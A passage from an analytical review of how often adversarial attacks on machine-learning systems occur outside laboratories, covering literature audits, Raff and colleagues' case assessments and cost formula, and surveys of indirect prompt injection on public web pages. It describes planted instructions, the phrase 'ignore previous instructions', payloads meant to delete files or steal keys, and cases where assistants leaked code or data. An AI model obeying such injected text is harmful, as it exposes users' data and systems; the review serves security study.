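|---|---|
| Focuses on attacks | 72% |
| Considers evasion | 52% |
| Considers only deep learning | 89% |
| Uses image data | 63% |
| Studies malware, phishing or intrusion detection | 5% |
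| Experiments on a real machine-learning system | 20% |
| Doesn't mention economics | 27% |
| Releases its source code | 51% |

Arp and colleagues audited mostly papers that use machine learning for security, so this review is better evidence about research on attacking models. Four in five of the reviewed papers did not test a real system, and very few studied tasks where criminals are known to try to evade a detector. But a laboratory test can be realistic, as when researchers attacked the public copy of Gmail's file-type model. The review also has no count of the threat models that gave the attacker implausible powers.

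Fifty-seven percent of the papers tried to measure some kind of cost. Attack papers usually counted queries, and defence papers usually measured the loss of performance. Only three papers gave an amount in dollars, and none counted people's time, according to Apruzzese and colleagues' slides.

Many descriptions of the attacker were hard to compare. Two papers described a "white-box" attacker, but only the first paper's attacker knew the training data. A third paper's attacker had much the same knowledge as the second's but was called "grey-box". One paper described its attacker as having both "no access to the target model" and "API access to the target model" in the same sentence.

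The researchers therefore want authors to stop using the "box" terms and to state what the attacker knows about each component of the system, which is part of the first of their four positions. (The website for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* mentions five, but the paper and the slides list four.) Second, they say that authors must estimate costs for attacker and defender, including human effort, in their threat models. Third, they ask companies and academics to work together, for instance through rewards for reporting flaws or by publishing outlines of real systems. Finally, they ask researchers to release their code, and ask others in the field to learn from mistakes in it instead of assigning blame.

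They also defend research on defences against attackers with limited knowledge, which some critics think violates Kerckhoffs's principle. Such attackers are likely in practice, so defending against them can be useful. How useful depends on how quickly other attackers learn the remaining details of the system.

### Eight "real-world" attacks

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, took most of their cases from it and added well-known papers presented as practical. For each case they asked whether a malicious attacker had carried it out, whether it would achieve a real attacker's goal, and whether the attacker had an easier method or the defender had a simpler remedy. The table summarises their account.

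| Case | Who carried it out | Raff and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising malware as trusted software | Researchers, who informed the company | A real weakness that was hard to fix without a more robust model |
| Copying a translation service | Academics | Copying all its languages would be harder than building a rival |
| Finding a face-recognition company's data on an open server | A third party, who reported it | A lapse in ordinary security |
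| Hiding from face recognition with a printed patch on a hat | Academics | The patch would attract attention |
| Evading a company's spam filter | Researchers, who informed the company | Other parts of the filter still worked |
| Passing a Chinese tax system's face check | Criminals | Better identity checks would have helped |
| Copying Google's search results | Microsoft, according to Google | Microsoft denied it, and Google suffered little |
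| Fooling a voice-recognition system with added sound | Academics | The attack needed a known room and a fixed distance |

Six of the eight cases were academic experiments or weaknesses reported to the company. Only the tax fraud was a crime with a known loss, about 77 million dollars. The criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to impersonate people and submit false invoices. Raff and colleagues think that fingerprints or in-person registration would have made this much harder, so none of the eight cases involved a confirmed criminal who achieved a goal when no simpler defence was available.

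However, they excluded manual attacks, such as the poisoning of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to post racist messages, which embarrassed the company. If real attackers mostly use simple methods, this exclusion removes many of the cases most likely to be real. The eight cases are evidence that people use "real-world" loosely, but not that attacks on models are rare.

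### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues use a simple formula to argue that most companies should not train their models to resist adversarial examples. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, the robust model is better when:

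p × A > z

If accuracy is 95% and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worthwhile only if it loses no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Gmail's file-type model from 99% to 97%, so by the same calculation it would be worthwhile only if more than 2% of attachments were attacks.

An attack may do far more damage than an ordinary mistake. If an attack costs cₐ and an ordinary error costs cₙ, the same assumptions give:

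cₐ × p × (A − z) > cₙ × (1 − p) × z

Given Gmail's two accuracy figures and one attack per 10,000 files, an attack would have to do about 206 times as much harm as an ordinary error. That is plausible if the error only sends a harmless file to the wrong scanner and the attack delivers malware. So the formula alone doesn't support a general recommendation.

The result depends heavily on p, and Raff and colleagues chose its values by judgement. They set p near zero for all poisoning and all white-box attacks, with exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models other products depend on. They also expect attackers to start targeting models once companies have blocked easier kinds of attack. Incident records can't provide a better estimate of p, because they list attacks but don't count the ordinary inputs that the same systems handled.

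### Hidden instructions on public web pages

The records from 2025 and 2026 are mostly about language models. In prompt injection, someone writes instructions into text that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's instructions. The injection is indirect if the text is on a web page or in a document that the model reads while doing a task.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 typical phrases. They reviewed the matches and removed things like tutorials about the attack, which left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Searching two services that scan internet servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The table shows what the writers of these instructions seemed to want. Some instructions appear in more than one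 row.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Spoil or disrupt the model's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Change the task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 10 |

The most common instruction, which appeared 3,504 times, told the model to return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class this as offensive, but a site owner may use it to stop companies from collecting the site's text. Site operators wrote about 80% of the instructions in the main collection. Few of the people who wrote instructions resemble the criminals in most threat models. The closest are those who tried to obtain secrets and those who wrote the 157 instructions to run commands, some of which would delete data.

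The researchers tested the instructions in 5,200 trials by asking 13 models to summarise pages that contained them. The highest success rate was 8%, for smaller models that received only the page's text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models also received information about the page's structure. These trials also took place in a laboratory, so the web search shows that people plant instructions, but not how often assistants in real use have obeyed them.

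Khodayari and colleagues searched for familiar phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so they could not find instructions from careful attackers, who would avoid those words. Their count is therefore a minimum. They report that 99% of the instructions they found tried to replace the model's task outright, which probably makes attackers look cruder than they are.

Google ran a similar search of a public archive of web pages. It found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to improve search rankings, according to daily.dev's summary. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though the percentage alone doesn't show how many cases there were. One instruction told AI assistants to delete all the files on a user's machine. Google thought it unlikely to succeed, according to Shamelessly Plugged's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing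 the Web* (2026). Google left out social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, so its search covered only part of the public web.

Security companies describe more threatening examples. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes instructions on live sites intended to commit financial fraud, destroy data and steal the keys that programs use to log in to services. In March 2026, Unit 42, the threat-research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported the first attempt it had observed to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. The attacker in this case had an obvious way to make money, unlike those in most laboratory demonstrations. But ten examples and one first sighting don't show how common these attacks are, and companies that sell security products benefit when a new threat seems serious.

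### Demonstrations and damage

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) includes a list of incidents that mixes several kinds of evidence. One entry is an email that makes an AI assistant steal data and send the same email to the user's contacts. The paper labels it a laboratory demonstration that nobody has observed elsewhere. Another is a serious flaw in a Microsoft product, which the company fixed and said nobody had exploited. In a third, a hidden instruction made GitLab's coding assistant send private source code to "the attacker", but the entry doesn't make clear whether this was a thief or a researcher.

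A paper cited in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which proposes a register of failures by AI agents, describes the Microsoft flaw, EchoLeak, in its title as "the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit". "Real-world" here means that the attack worked on a product people used, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim that a criminal stole somebody's data.

Much of the harm recorded in general incident databases involved no attack. In March 2026 the AI Incident Database contained 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Journalists, users and researchers submit the cases, which include discrimination and misinformation, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). The number of reports has more than tripled since Apruzzese and colleagues searched the database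 in 2022. But the totals can't show whether attacks on models have become more common, because there are about four reports per incident and the growth may reflect wider use of AI or more press coverage.

### Attacks carried out by AI systems

Most cases in which criminals use AI as a tool are not attacks on AI systems, but the Chinese tax fraud was, because the criminals used deepfakes to fool a face-recognition system. Automation matters to the cost argument even when the target is a model. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part of a criminal's attack is engineering a tool that can produce many varied attacks without recognisable traces, rather than the optimisation. An AI system that did this engineering cheaply would remove much of the cost. According to daily.dev, Google expects automation to make prompt injection more common and more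 sophisticated. But automation can't reveal which of Facebook's layers blocked a post, and it may trigger the first one. It also makes simple attacks cheaper, so criminals will switch to sophisticated ones only if the balance between the two changes.

### What an empty record can show

Critics of laboratory attacks often argue that nobody has seen criminals use them. In 2026 elShehaby and Matrawy repeated that there was no concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients to evade detection. They relied on an earlier paper by Apruzzese and others and did not search again, so their statement adds no new evidence.

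The less likely an attack is to be reported, the less we can conclude from a lack of reports. A fraud that costs 77 million dollars eventually appears in somebody's accounts. Evasion may leave no record. If a company later finds malware that its detector missed, it may blame an employee's mistake or an ordinary gap in the detector, or keep the matter private. The lack of records is fairly good evidence against frequent, costly and visible attacks on models, but poor evidence against quiet evasion, membership inference or model stealing.

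Even a complete record would describe only the attacks people chose under the conditions at the time. If a company fixes its phishing detector so that altered logos no longer fool it, some phishers will give up and others will try something harder. The earlier record can't show how many will do each. It does show that attackers already exploit simple weaknesses, so the company should fix those first.

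Companies could measure the share of attacks better than outsiders can. Raff and colleagues recommend choosing some of a model's decisions at random and checking them thoroughly. Unlike the phishing study, this would include inputs that the model confidently accepted. If the company checks n random inputs and finds no attacks, it can be about 95% confident that the true share is below:

3 / n

Reviewers would have to check about 30,000 inputs and find no attacks to establish that fewer than one input in 10,000 is an attack. Even then, the result would cover only attacks that they could recognise.
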